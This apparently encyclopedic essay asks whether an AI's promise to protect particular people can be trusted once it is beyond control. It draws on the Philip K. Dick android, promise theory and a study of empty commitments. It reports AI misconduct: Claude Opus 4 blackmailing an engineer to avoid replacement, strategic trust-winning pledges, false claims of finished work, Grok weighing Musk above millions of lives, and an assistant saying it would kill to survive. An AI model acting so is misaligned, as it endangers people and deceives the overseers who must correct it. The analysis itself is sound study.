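# Can an Agent's Promise to Protect Particular People Be Believed Once It Is in Control?

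## What the question is, and the robot that promised to keep its friends safe

A pledge of protection is a statement by an agent that it will protect certain named people in the future. Guardians, regents and bodyguards have long made such pledges. The hardest to judge are those about a future in which the agent has control, meaning that others can no longer punish it, overrule it or switch it off. In current discussion the agent is usually an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the worry is that once people can no longer supervise it, it may have no need to honour pledges it made while it depended on them. The problem involves game theory, the philosophy of promises, and how particular machines come to produce particular words.

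An early and rather comic example raises most of the difficulties with such promises. In 2011 the American public broadcaster PBS showed an interview with an android that Hanson Robotics had built to look and talk like the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick, who had died in 1982. The interviewer asked whether robots would one day take over the world. *Sci-fi author's robotic clone plans to keep humans in a 'people zoo'* (Love, 2015) transcribes the reply. The android called the interviewer its friend and said, "I'll remember my friends, and I'll be good to you". It promised to do so "even if I evolve into Terminator" (the killing machine of the 1984 film), and to keep the interviewer "warm and safe in my people-zoo". The interviewer laughed, and Electric Literature's *Philip K. Dick Robot Will "Keep You Warm and Safe in My People Zoo"* describes the laugh as uncomfortable.

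The reply is a nearly complete pledge. The android makes it, and it covers at least one named person, the interviewer. It also concerns a future in which people could hardly punish or switch off a machine like the Terminator. But a zoo keeps its occupants captive as well as safe, so it is unclear what the android promised.

### How the first android composed its replies

The builders described the first version of the android in two papers. *Upending the Uncanny Valley* (Hanson, Olney and colleagues, 2005) covers the whole machine, and *Dialogue Generation for Robotic Portraits* (Olney, 2007) explains the conversation software. Speech recognition turned a visitor's words into text, and the program then looked for a fitting reply among things Dick had already said or written. It searched fourteen of his major works, four volumes of letters, four biographies containing interviews, and fifteen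 shorter items such as speeches and stories.

The search used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method for measuring how similar two passages are. The software builds a table with a row for each word and a column for each paragraph, and each cell counts how often the word occurs there, with extra weight for rare and distinctive words. It then compresses the table by discarding the dimensions that account for the least variation, which places words that appear in similar contexts close together. The software represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, and measures the similarity of a question *q* to a stored answer *d* as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|). A question about religion can therefore retrieve an answer about religion even if the two share few words.

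For each question, the software retrieved twenty passages this way. A chatterbot, a program that matches patterns in the input to prewritten replies, supplied one more. (In the 2005 description, the chatterbot takes over only when the question gives the main program too little to work with, but in Olney's later account its reply competes with the other twenty.) As part of scoring the candidates, the program projected each one's vector onto the space spanned by the earlier utterances. The part inside that space measured relevance, and the part at right angles to it measured new information, so a word-for-word repetition scored as fully relevant but adding nothing new. The android spoke the candidate with the best estimated chance of being a good response. If that candidate ended on a word that seldom ends a conversational turn, the program added the runner-up.

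Olney says explicitly that the method uses no underlying representation of meaning, so nothing in it stands for a friend, a danger or a later date. It could still produce fitting answers, though in Olney's sample conversation the android discusses the I Ching and in its next turn asks whether the subject is an animal, a vegetable or a mineral. Olney had two judges rate sixty question-and-answer pairs, in which the answers were Dick's own, random or generated by the software. The judges found the generated answers significantly more computer-like than Dick's, but no significant difference in length, accuracy, relevance or clarity. Olney concludes that the program was indistinguishable from Dick on those four counts, but two judges are too few to establish that, and on the six-point scale for relevance Dick's own paragraphs averaged 4.65 and the generated ones 3.80. Random paragraphs averaged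 2.50, so the software was doing something right. Even so, a listener who hears an apt reply from such a machine learns very little about what lies behind it.

The android that said "I'll remember my friends" could do so in a limited sense. Hanson and colleagues gave it face recognition that stored each new face for later comparison, and other software that identified members of Dick's family and circle. The papers describe no component that could protect a friend.

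### What is unknown about the "people zoo" reply

PBS may have filmed a different machine from the first android. Hanson Robotics' page *Philip K Dick* says that android disappeared on a flight from Dallas to San Francisco in late 2005, and that the company developed a new version in 2011 with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO. The new version had "a completely different machine intelligence", according to Evans in *Philip K. Dick's Androids*. But *Screw Electric Sheep! Androids Dream of People Zoos*, a blog post by the company Emerj about the PBS interview, attributes the android's answers to latent semantic analysis and pre-programmed replies, much as the builders had explained the first android's. The post gives no source, and its writer may just have been relying on the older papers.

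The reply mentions the Terminator, and Dick died two years before *The Terminator* reached cinemas, so the android cannot have retrieved the reply whole from his books or interviews. Somebody may have written it in advance, expecting a journalist to ask about robots taking over. The builders of the first android could script rules of any complexity for it, and a visitor's account on ibiblio lists canned answers (its favourite colour was green) among its three ways of responding. Newer software may instead have assembled the sentence from several sources. A human author seems most likely, but no published account by the builders settles the question.

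### Prediction, intention and commitment

Even with a full record of the software, we would not know what kind of statement the reply was. The possibilities are easier to see in a human case. Suppose a dying woman asks her brother to raise her two children on the money she is leaving, and he answers, "I will."

He may be predicting his own behavior from what he knows of his character, as his sister might. Later events will prove the prediction right or wrong. He can make it without resolving to do anything, just as people can predict that they will lose their temper at Christmas without intending to.

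Or he may be reporting a present intention, that he now plans to bring up the children. If he does plan to when he says so, the report is true, even if he changes his mind two years later. A sister who is convinced that he is sincere has learned what he plans now, but not whether he will carry it out.

His words may also be a commitment, or come with one. A commitment is a present fact about an agent or its situation that makes a later action more likely even when that action no longer benefits the agent. It can be a fact about the man himself, if he is someone who does what he said he would do because he said it, even at a real loss to himself. It can also be a fact about his circumstances, if he signs a deed under which he forfeits the money on the day the children leave his house.

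These don't always occur together in practice. The brother can be sincere but have nothing to bind him when he tires of the arrangement. He can also sign the deed intending to get out of it, and then find that he can't. His sister might predict his behaviour better than he does.

On the published descriptions, the first Dick android could not have meant "I'll be good to you" in any of these ways. A prediction would have required some information about the android's own future, which was meant to bring drastic change. Love quotes Hanson Robotics' ambition to develop it until it reaches "self-reinventing super-intelligence". An intention would have required some internal state that later steered the android towards keeping the interviewer safe. A commitment would have required it to lose something by making the promise or by forgetting it, and it stood to lose nothing either way. The rebuilt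 android may have been different, though nothing in the accounts of it suggests so. A more capable system could meet one of these requirements and fail the others, and a listener who doesn't distinguish them will take proof that the system is sincere as proof that it is safe.

### The terms, with the brother as the example

A *goal system* is whatever inside an agent ranks outcomes and selects its actions, including what it says. In the brother, it is the mixture of affection, fear and habit that determines what he does. In a chess program, it is the scoring of positions and the search for moves that lead to high scores. The nearest thing in the first Dick android was the procedure that ranked twenty-one candidate replies by how well they suited the conversation, and the ranking did not depend on what would happen to the interviewer.

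An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake. If the children's welfare is a final goal for the brother, he will want them to be well even if nobody will ever know what he did for them. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues only because it serves another goal, and drops when it no longer does. A brother who is kind to the children to keep his relatives' good opinion may behave identically for years, but he has reason to stop once the relatives have emigrated.

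In this example, the brother has *control* once his sister is dead, the money is in his account and no court or relative is watching. An AI system would have control if its operators could no longer correct it or shut it down.

*Cheap talk* is a message that requires no sacrifice to send and binds nobody, such as the brother's remark over dinner that the children will want for nothing. It can be true, and it can be useful when both sides want the same thing. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor, for example, have no reason to lie about which side they will take. But it is weak evidence when a liar would gain by using the same words. The devoted brother and the greedy one both say "I will" at the bedside, so the words don't help us tell them apart. Game theorists call it *pooling* when agents that would keep a promise and agents that would break it say the same thing.

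The sister may then leave the money with a bank, which will pay the school fees but do nothing else for the children. She would have preferred her brother, and he would have been glad to agree, but both can see that he will later have reason to spend the money on himself. In a *commitment problem* like this one, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it. An honest brother faces this problem as much as anyone, and may be the first to ask for a deed that legally binds him.

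### Why "commitment or mere output" is a poor choice

A statement can be both output and a real commitment, though people who hear a reply like the android's tend to ask which it was. Calling the words output describes where they came from, while whether they are a commitment depends on what will cause the promised action later. Every promise is an output of whatever drives the speaker. The brother's "I will" comes from a brain shaped by his upbringing, a wish to comfort his sister and perhaps an interest in the money, and nobody thinks his word is worthless just because it has causes.

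The android said much the same thing. When the PBS interviewer brought up Descartes and asked whether it thought, it replied, in Emerj's transcription, that everything humans, animals and robots do "is programmed to a degree". Emerj treats this as an evasion, and it does evade the question about thinking. The reply makes a fair but limited point about promises, because some speech is better evidence than other speech even though all speech has causes.

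An automated message can be more reliable than a heartfelt promise. Suppose a theatre's booking system sends a customer the message "We are holding seat F12 for you." No mind formed any intention about this customer, but the message is excellent evidence that the seat will be free, because the program that sends it also enters the customer's name against F12 and blocks the seat from being sold again. By contrast, a man who swears on New Year's Eve that he will never drink again may mean it completely, but a friend who has heard the same vow in four previous years would be unwise to bet on it.

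A listener needs to know whether the output predicts later conduct, and why it would. The words and the conduct may have a common cause, as in the booking system, or in a brother whose love for the children moves him both to promise and to act. The words may also help cause the conduct, because the speaker cares about keeping his word or because other people will hold him to it. The reason matters because a record of kept promises may not predict what an agent will do once it is in control. If it kept its word because others could punish it, that record was built while they still could, and the agent loses that reason once they can't.

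A person deciding whether to rely on a machine's promise needs to know what the machine will do, and an agent can understand a promise and still break it. One might object that a promise requires understanding and responsibility, so a machine lacking both has promised nothing and there is nothing to judge. This may be right about blame, since it would be odd to accuse the Dick android of breaking faith, but the person must still judge whether to rely on what the machine said.

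Anyone judging a pledge therefore has to answer several questions in order, because each answer narrows the next question. What exactly does the pledge promise, to which people, and which agent is making it? What process produced the words, and is that process connected to what the agent will later do? Will the goals behind the words last until the pledge has to be kept? What reason will the agent have to keep it once it is in control? If that reason gives out, does anything still bind the agent, and could an outsider tell a bound agent from an unbound one that talks the same way? How have people and AI systems behaved after making promises of this kind? Given these answers, how likely is it that the named people will be safe, and what should anyone do differently?

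## Working out what has been promised, and by whom

When the brother says "I will" at his sister's bedside, he leaves most of his promise unstated. He might mean to raise the children himself or to send them to boarding school, and he hasn't said whether he would sell his house for them. His sister can fill in the gaps from what she knows of him. Few people know a machine that well, so anyone judging its pledge should first write it out in full, including whom the machine will protect and from what, what it will spend or take from others to do so, how long the protection lasts, and who may release the machine from the pledge.

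The table does this for the android's reply and for a version of the brother's promise that a careful lawyer might draft.

| Question | The android's reply | The brother's promise, drafted with care |
|---|---|---|
| Which people? | The interviewer and other "friends" | The two children, by full name and date of birth |
| Protected from what? | Cold and danger, but not captivity | Hunger, violence and neglect, without cutting them off from school or friends |
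| At what cost? | No answer | All of the inheritance and a third of his income, but nothing that belongs to anyone else |
| For how long? | No end date | Until the younger child turns twenty-one |
| Who may release the pledger? | No answer | The sister while she lives, then each child from the age of eighteen |

### How a zoo could keep the promise

Promises to keep someone safe vary in strength. The weakest is a promise not to attack the person, which an agent could keep while letting them starve. A stronger promise is to stop other people from harming them. The strongest is to guarantee that nothing harms them at all, which gives the agent a reason to stop them from riding motorcycles, meeting strangers and eventually going outside. An agent that promised to keep someone "warm and safe" could fully keep its promise by confining them in a heated enclosure with a good doctor.

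The philosopher John Searle's conditions for promising explain what is wrong with this. In *What is a Speech Act?*, Searle (1965) holds that a promise is defective if the hearer does not want the thing promised. He separates promises from threats on the same ground, since "a threat is a pledge to do something to you, not for you". The interviewer presumably wanted warmth and safety but not the zoo, so the android's sentence is part promise and part threat. Searle also requires that it not already be obvious that the speaker will do what is promised. A happily married man who promises not to desert his wife next week, he says, will probably worry her more than he comforts her. An unprompted promise of protection from a machine has a somewhat similar effect, though in this case the interviewer had asked.

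Listing the freedoms the person keeps would help, but any list will have gaps. A promise to keep the person safe and at least as free as they are today would be harder to evade.

The promise also needs to state how much, or at most how much, the agent will give up to protect the named people. Otherwise the agent may keep it only while protecting them requires no sacrifice. Protecting them may also harm other people. A bodyguard can keep a client safe in a crowd by shooting anyone who comes near, and an agent in control could keep two people comfortable by taking land and food from everyone else. The named people might not want to be protected in these ways.

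*Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) represents a commitment between software agents as a record with entries for the debtor (the agent that owes the action), the creditor (the agent to which it is owed), the content, any condition, and the time period. The content may have to become true at some moment in the period, like a payment, or stay true throughout it, like a fixed price. Protection is of the second kind, which counts as violated at the first lapse and as fulfilled only when the period ends. A pledge to protect someone forever can therefore never count as fulfilled, and at any time the most anyone can say is that it hasn't been broken yet. The scheme also treats a violation as final. That would be a poor rule for guardians, so a pledge meant to last for decades should state that the rest of the duty continues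 after a lapse.

### Who may release the pledger

The person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes H. L. A. Hart's account, in which the promisee gains temporary authority over what the promisor does in the matter. Similarly, in Fornara and Colombetti's software, only the creditor, the party to whom a commitment is owed, can cancel it.

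An agent in control could abuse this rule by threatening the named people or wearing them down until they released it. A pledge that nobody can cancel would remove that incentive, and Pruss (2015) gives a reason to think such promises are possible. A manager's promise to fire an employee who is late to one more important meeting would be pointless if the employee could cancel it on arriving late. But protection that the protected person cannot refuse brings back the problem of the zoo. A workable pledge probably has to allow release except when the agent obtained it by pressure, and once the agent is in control, nobody else may be able to enforce that exception.

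Another difficulty is that the brother makes his promise to the dying woman and not to her children, so someone has to speak for them after her death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosopher Albrecht that an adult already responsible for a child can accept a promise on the child's behalf, even when that adult is also the one promising. If the brother becomes the children's guardian, he may therefore both make the promise and accept it for them. Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that whoever can bind can also release, so a man bound only to himself is not bound. *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* defends a kind of obligation that a person owes to someone else but can end at will. Friends may find such an arrangement useful, but it would be worth very little from an agent in control.

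### Picking out the same person years later

Fornara and Colombetti's system uses an identifier for each party. Real people are harder to identify because thousands can share a name. A name used in conversation refers to one person only because something connects it to them, such as the speaker's memory or a record. A machine that keeps the name "Anna Novak" but loses that connection cannot tell which Anna Novak it promised to protect.

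Descriptions have a different weakness, because the people who fit them change. "The children living in my house" covers the sister's children only until the brother sends them away. "My friends" is worse, since the pledger can shrink the list itself by becoming less friendly. A safer pledge uses the description only to fix a list of individuals when it is made, and keeps covering them even if they stop fitting the description.

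It is usually easy to tell whether someone is the same individual over time. The same living body persists from year to year, and each day's memories, habits and plans develop from those of the day before. Physical and mental continuity nearly always go together, but advanced dementia can separate them. If a man promised to protect his sister's child, most people would think he had broken his word if he abandoned the child after a brain injury had destroyed the child's memories. In that case, the body seems the better guide to who should be protected.

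Copying separates them more sharply. Suppose an agent promises a woman named Maria that it will keep her safe for life. Years later, once in control, it scans her brain and runs a simulation detailed enough that the simulated Maria remembers the promise. Nobody can do this now. The woman herself then falls ill, and the agent withholds an expensive treatment, arguing that Maria is safe inside the computer.

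If the pledge is owed to whoever has Maria's body, the agent has broken it. If it is owed to whoever continues her memories and character, the answer is less clear, because both the woman and the simulation do. They cannot both be Maria in the strict sense, since there are two of them and one can suffer while the other does not. The woman in the hospital bed can still be harmed, and the copy's wellbeing does not help her, even if, as someone might reply, strict identity never mattered and Maria cared that somebody with her memories and projects should go on living.

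Maria could settle the matter in advance without resolving the philosophical question. The pledge to her could state that a copy of her is no substitute for protecting the living woman, and that the agent must also protect a copy if she would want that. It should also state that a copy cannot release the agent from its duty to her. Otherwise the agent could alter the copy until it agreed to whatever the agent proposed.

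Maria's wishes may also change without any copying. At forty she asks for protection from every danger, and at sixty she wants to sail across the Atlantic alone. She can use her power of release to cancel that part of the promise and go. This works less well if the agent has spent twenty years persuading her that she would be happier in an enclosure. The agent would then have largely produced her consent at sixty, so the pledge needs a rule about changes the agent itself causes.

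### Which agent is making the promise

Everyone at the bedside knows who has promised, because the brother is one man with one body. But if a chatbot called Robin tells a user, "I'll look after you and your daughter," the promise could come from any of at least five things.

The promiser might be the single conversation, which ends when the user closes the window. It might be Robin, the persona, but a persona can consist of little more than a name and a paragraph of instructions, and the company can rewrite the paragraph or run Robin on a different model. It might be the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. The same weights may be running thousands of other conversations at that moment, with no trace of this promise in any of them. A fourth candidate is the company that runs the model, which can own property and appear in court but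 may not know that anyone has promised anything. The last is a successor system, which may be the most likely of the five to have control one day but may not exist yet.

The choice matters because a promise does not pass automatically from one of these to another. Searle writes that he cannot promise that someone else will do something, though he can promise to see that they do it. Fornara and Colombetti adopt a similar rule for software, under which an agent without authority over another cannot directly commit it. It can only make a request, which creates what they call a precommitment that the other agent may accept or reject. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius had already addressed the problem in his chapter *On Promises*, where he considers what follows when ambassadors exceed their instructions.

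By this rule, Robin's sentence commits neither the company nor a successor system. At most it is a request to them. The company is better placed to make the promise, because it has authority over its systems and can build the promise into the next one. But it loses that authority when a system gains control, so it can commit to passing the promise on but cannot enforce it afterwards. A listener should look for an agent that will still exist when the protection is due, will have a record of the promise, and will be able to act on it. If no single agent meets all three requirements, one agent has to pass the promise to another, and the listener needs to know how.

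### Promising what one cannot do

A promise also fails if the pledger has no means of keeping it. On the speaker's ability, Searle's 1965 paper requires only that a sincere speaker believe the act possible, though writers on the subject often credit him with the stronger condition that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform the act. He does not list this belief separately because he thinks that anyone who intends to do something already believes that they can. A speaker who is honestly mistaken about their own powers therefore meets the requirement. Even a promise that fails a condition may still be a promise, since Searle's chapter *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969) allows that some defects do not prevent a promise from being made.

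Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, adopt the stronger condition and turn it into a test for language models. They call a promise an empty commitment if the promised action is due after the current turn and neither the agent's tools nor the software that runs the agent can bring it about. A turn starts with a user's message and ends when the agent stops to wait for the next one. Anyone who knows the agent's configuration can detect an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it, whereas a broken promise shows up only later.

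They distinguish three ways a promise can be empty. In a capability failure, the agent lacks the tool it needs, as when it offers to email a summary but has no access to email. In a temporal failure, the agent will not be running when it has to act. For example, "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the agent runs only when the user writes. In an agentive failure, somebody else would have to act and the agent cannot give them the task, as in "A colleague will call you back."

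An agent that has the right tool must still use it. Tang and colleagues call a feasible promise *anchored* if the agent makes the necessary tool call in the same turn, for instance by creating a reminder when it promises one, and *unanchored* otherwise. They also count false claims of finished work, such as "Reminder set" when the agent has not set one.

The test used 293 requests that invite a promise, such as asking for a reminder to pay the rent. Four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), with 8 to 14 billion parameters, answered in five setups: with no tools, with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and with the basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a lasting memory, or a ticket system for passing work to people. With no tools and no information about their situation, the models failed in 45.9% of responses, making empty commitments in 37.2% and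 false claims in 8.7%. Individual models' failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. A scheduler brought the average down to 14.8%, a ticket system to 23.7%, and a memory to 28.8%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the one frontier model in the study, failed in only 4.4% of its responses without tools. It mostly told users that it could not do what they asked, or explained how they could do it themselves. It also judged every reply in the study, including its own, so its low failure rate warrants a little caution.

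The figure of 45.9% also needs qualifying. When Tang and colleagues compared the automatic checker with human annotators, the checker caught 92% of the failures the annotators found, but the annotators agreed with only 69% of the failures it flagged. Discounting all the disputed cases leaves a rate of at least 31.5%. Slightly more than half of the requests came from templates, and the rate was 26.2% on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands. Every request in the test also asks for something to happen later, which users seldom asked of chatbots in the past. In logs from 2023 and 2024, Tang and colleagues estimate about 0.4 empty commitments per thousand replies. The study is therefore good evidence that small models will promise the impossible when a request invites it, but weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use.

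Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to tell the models in plain sentences what they could and could not do between messages. Another was to give them firmer instructions to call the right tool or decline. The third was to have the checker flag bad replies for the same model to rewrite. Each remedy risks over-refusal, in which a model declines a request it could have carried out. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the small models.

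| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Firm instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A model with no tools cannot over-refuse, so honesty has no downside in that setup. Rewriting offered the best trade-off overall, although it raised over-refusal by 5.0 points in the setup with a memory. None of the remedies got the models to use the scheduler reliably. The models mostly learned to promise less, which would still be an improvement for a pledge of protection.

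The role a model played also affected what it promised. When the small models played a support agent for an invented utility company, they failed less often but made more promises on behalf of other people. Without tools, 27.3% of the commitments they volunteered were promises that a colleague or the team would act, compared with 1.3% when they played a general assistant. When they had a ticket system, these empty promises disappeared because the models could hand the task over. For this reason, a chatbot that says "we will keep you safe" deserves particular suspicion unless someone can show that the task has been handed over, as a ticket would.

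### "I'll remember my friends"

This sentence is an empty commitment when it comes from a system without lasting memory. It is a capability failure, because the system cannot carry the friends' names into a later conversation. Models also make this kind of promise readily. When asked to remember something for next time, the small models without tools failed in 82% of responses, and in 56% even after Tang and colleagues had told them that they do not remember past conversations. The promise of protection fails too, because an agent that cannot tell who its friends were cannot single them out.

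Adding a memory helps only if the system writes to it. In the setup with a memory tool, 10.4% of the small models' responses contained a false claim that something had been saved. A listener who hears "I'll remember you" from such a system should ask to see the entry and check whether it identifies one particular person or just reads "user is a friend". The first Dick android, which stored faces, would have done better on this test than many chatbots. But a stored face would only help it remember a friend. Treating that friend well would require a separate mechanism, which the android lacked.

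The test is limited when a promise concerns a future in which the agent has control. Tang and colleagues judge a promise by what the agent can do now, but an agent that gains control will presumably have gained new powers by then. A promise of protection that the agent cannot keep today might be easy to keep later, if the agent is still committed to it.

Other people may preserve an agent's promise. The android's words to the interviewer survive in several transcripts of the broadcast, and a later system could read them and learn that a robot had once promised to be good to this person. By Tang and colleagues' definition, the android's commitment would still be empty, because nothing within its own reach preserved the promise. The later system would be a different agent and would owe the interviewer nothing under that promise unless it chose to take it on.

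## Finding out what produced the words

A pledge can be clear, feasible and addressed to the right people and still have nothing to do with what the agent later does. The brother at the bedside might say "I will" because that is what people say to the dying, because the family lawyer told him to, because he wants the money, or because he loves the children and knows it. A language model's pledge can come from a rough equivalent of any of these four, and each gives us reason to expect different conduct.

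### Four sources of a pledge

Language models learn by predicting text, including many stories about loyal robots, dutiful guardians and murderous computers. A model that imitates such text will promise to protect people when a promise is what would usually come next. The promise is weak evidence of how the model will act later, but it is some evidence, because a model working as an agent also chooses its actions by producing text. If it talks like a loyal guardian, it may act like one too, at least until its situation resembles a story in which the guardian turns on the people it protects.

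The pledge may instead come from a role, like the Robin persona, that a company assigned through a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. If the prompt describes a devoted companion, the model will sound devoted and may behave that way too, but anyone who can edit the prompt can change that, and so has some influence over whom the agent protects.

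Making a promise strategically requires more of the agent. Its goal system has to favour some outcome, and the agent has to work out that a promise would help bring it about by winning people's trust. Protecting the named people is then only an instrumental goal, useful while the agent needs their trust. This is a realistic possibility. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that researchers found that Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, can conceal its intentions.

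Finally, the agent may really be disposed to protect these people and may be reporting that disposition, which requires its words to depend on the disposition. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets conditions for a model's report about its own internal state that apply well to pledges. The report must be accurate, and it must have been different if the state had been different. The state must also influence the report inside the model, not just through the model reading its own earlier output and drawing conclusions. The last condition is that the model must register the state before reporting it, which is hard to show directly.

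A model can be accurate without meeting the other conditions. A transformer-based language model trained to describe itself as one will do so truthfully without having checked. The same is true of a model trained both to be kind and to call itself kind. A listener could still rely on its word for as long as the training keeps the claim true.

### Five tests, and what each source predicts

A listener can rephrase the question, ask for the opposite, swap the names, change the stakes, and compare what the agent says with what it chooses. The results should differ somewhat depending on which of the four sources produced the words.

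| Test | Imitation | Role | Strategy | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | Answer shifts with the wording | Answer holds until the prompt changes | Answer holds | Answer holds |
| Reverse the request | Opposite pledge comes as easily | Depends on what the role allows | Agent refuses, or argues and then returns | Agent refuses, or argues and then returns |
| Swap the names | Almost anyone gets the promise | Promise follows whoever the prompt favours | Promise follows whoever the agent needs | Same people stay protected, or everyone does |
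| Change the stakes | Answer follows the story | Answer follows the instructions | Protection ends when trust stops paying | Protection ends only at a high cost |
| Compare with choices | Loose match | Match while the prompt is in place | Match while the agent expects scrutiny | Match |

A rephrased question should keep the same facts. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), one prompt says a medical treatment saves 100 people and another says it lets 200 die. Since 300 people have the disease, the two descriptions mean the same thing, and an answer that changes between them is responding to the wording. People do this too, so a tester should expect some changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a survey in which people slightly favoured breaking a rule in some deliberately balanced dilemmas, and favoured it more after any of three changes of context. One changed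 answer doesn't prove that an agent, or a person, has no disposition.

Swapping names needs some care when the named people are private individuals. A model may well have learned an attitude to Elon Musk from its training text, but it can hardly have learned one to Anna Novak, whom that text never mentions. If it promises to protect her and anyone else the tester names, the promise may reflect a general kindness. That might be enough for her unless the agent has to choose between protecting her and protecting someone else.

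Tests with low stakes can miss exceptions to an agent's usual behavior. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 said the model "generally prefers" to preserve itself by ethical means. Its testers also built a scenario that left it little choice but to accept replacement or blackmail an engineer over an affair, and in most versions it chose blackmail. Testers who had tried only milder situations would have recorded the preference but missed that the model usually abandoned it when keeping to it meant being replaced.

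The table also shows that the tests as a whole are much better at exposing imitation and role-play than at exposing an agent that pledges protection to win trust. Such an agent has a strong incentive to answer consistently and to keep its pledge while it thinks someone may be checking.

### Grok argues against itself

On September 14, 2026, a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, whether AIs were going to kill everyone. Grok answered that AIs like itself had "no desire or plan to kill anyone" and that xAI's goals for it worked better with humanity thriving. The user then told it to play devil's advocate against its own response and to be "super harsh". Grok replied, "AIs will wipe you out. Deliberately." When the user asked it to be even harsher, it described turning children into coolant slurry. Nautilus reproduces the exchange.

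The second answer reveals no secret plan, because the user asked for a villain's speech. A school debater given the same instruction would also have argued the other side. When the Nautilus writer showed it the exchange, Claude attributed Grok's methods to science fiction tropes, which seems right.

But an innocent explanation for the second answer doesn't make the first more believable. Both are fluent and fit the request. The first even cites what xAI built Grok to do, as a company spokesman might. To learn more, a tester would have to ask the original question in many fresh conversations, with different wording and no hint of the desired answer. Asking again after the villain's speech would also help, because someone with a settled view can argue against it and then return to it.

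Grok had produced a similar pair of statements some months earlier, about sexualised images of two young girls that it had generated on December 28, 2025. *Grok'un sözde "özrü"*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, quotes a post expressing deep regret and another, soon afterwards, telling people who were upset to log off. A reader who saw only the first post would have taken it for remorse, but the article attributes both to how the questions were phrased.

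### Grok chooses Musk over a country

In November 2025 users found that Grok would praise Musk for almost anything and favour him in questions of life and death. The Daily Dot reports that when somebody asked it to choose between wiping out Slovakia, which has more than five million people, and disabling Musk's brain, it chose to wipe out Slovakia. Landymore, in *Grok Says It Would Kill Every Jewish Person on the Planet*, quotes another post, in which Grok preferred killing the world's roughly 16 million Jews to losing Musk's brain. It said his possible benefit to billions of people outweighed any loss below about half of humanity. Both posts have since been deleted.

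Musk responded on November 20 that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me" (MobileSyrup, 2025). Adversarial prompting means wording a request to push a model into saying what its makers don't want. His explanation covers the praise but doesn't mention the killing, and Landymore didn't report the second post until the following month. It is doubtful even for the praise. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that Musk never said how apparently straightforward questions could be adversarial, and The Daily Beast notes that many of them were open-ended.

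The posts are poor evidence of a settled preference. Grok put its limit at about 4.1 billion lives in the post about Jews. In another answer that Landymore quotes, about a self-driving car that must hit either Musk or a million homeless people, the limit was "say, 1 billion". If Grok had a real exchange rate between Musk and other people, replacing a switch with a car should not change it by a factor of four. Despite its headline, Gizmodo's *Grok Would Still Choose Killing All Jews Over Destroying Elon Musk's Brain* (2025) reports that Grok chose to destroy Musk's brain when Gizmodo's staff gave it the dilemma. It gave the same answer when they added that this would destroy Grok too. One retest can't show whether Grok's answers vary by chance or xAI had changed something in between.

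Strategy is an unlikely explanation, since the posts embarrassed the person a scheming Grok would most need to please. A role is more plausible, and an earlier episode shows how little it takes to create one. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI traced the cause through experiments that included ablations, in which it removed parts to see what changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints the company's explanation, which blamed a few lines of instructions, including one to reply "just like a human" and match the tone of the post. xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" to be engaging. Nobody has published a comparable experiment for the Musk posts. Still, a few lines that can displace what a company calls core values can also displace a promise to Anna Novak.

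### An assistant says it would kill to survive

In the third case, a longer conversation in 2026, the Australian cybersecurity specialist Mark Vos spent more than fifteen hours trying to break down an AI assistant called Jarvis, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Supercar Blondie's *An AI assistant said it would wipe out humanity to survive*, relaying a report in The Australian, says that when Vos asked whether it would kill someone to preserve itself, Jarvis first denied it, then said under further questioning that it would. SlashGear's *AI Says It'll Kill To Survive* adds that the assistant later withdrew the statement, blaming "conversational pressure" and saying that it did not reflect its true character.

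Jarvis said no, then yes, then no, all in one long conversation in which each reply helped to shape the next. Pressure could have produced the retraction as easily as the confession, so neither the yes nor the final no is clearly the truth. To find out how often the model would give each answer, Mark Vos would have needed to repeat the question in many separate sessions. His website promotes a book about the test, so he has an interest in the test sounding dramatic.

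SlashGear's writer put the same question to two ordinary chatbots, and at least one flatly said no. A colleague then tried a model whose trained refusals had been removed, and it agreed to sacrifice a human life if this let it continue helping others. This suggests safety training accounts for a good part of such denials. The denials could still be true, because safety training may change what a model does as well as what it says, but someone who can alter the model may be able to undo both changes.

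The case matters for pledges even if Jarvis never wanted to kill. If fifteen hours of talk can move an assistant from a refusal to a threat, similar talk might get it to withdraw a promise, and the people talking to it may not be friendly to those it promised to protect.

### Can a model say what it would do?

Jarvis's retraction was a claim about itself, and a pledge usually includes a claim about the agent making it. If models had some inside knowledge of their own tendencies, we could learn about those tendencies just by asking.

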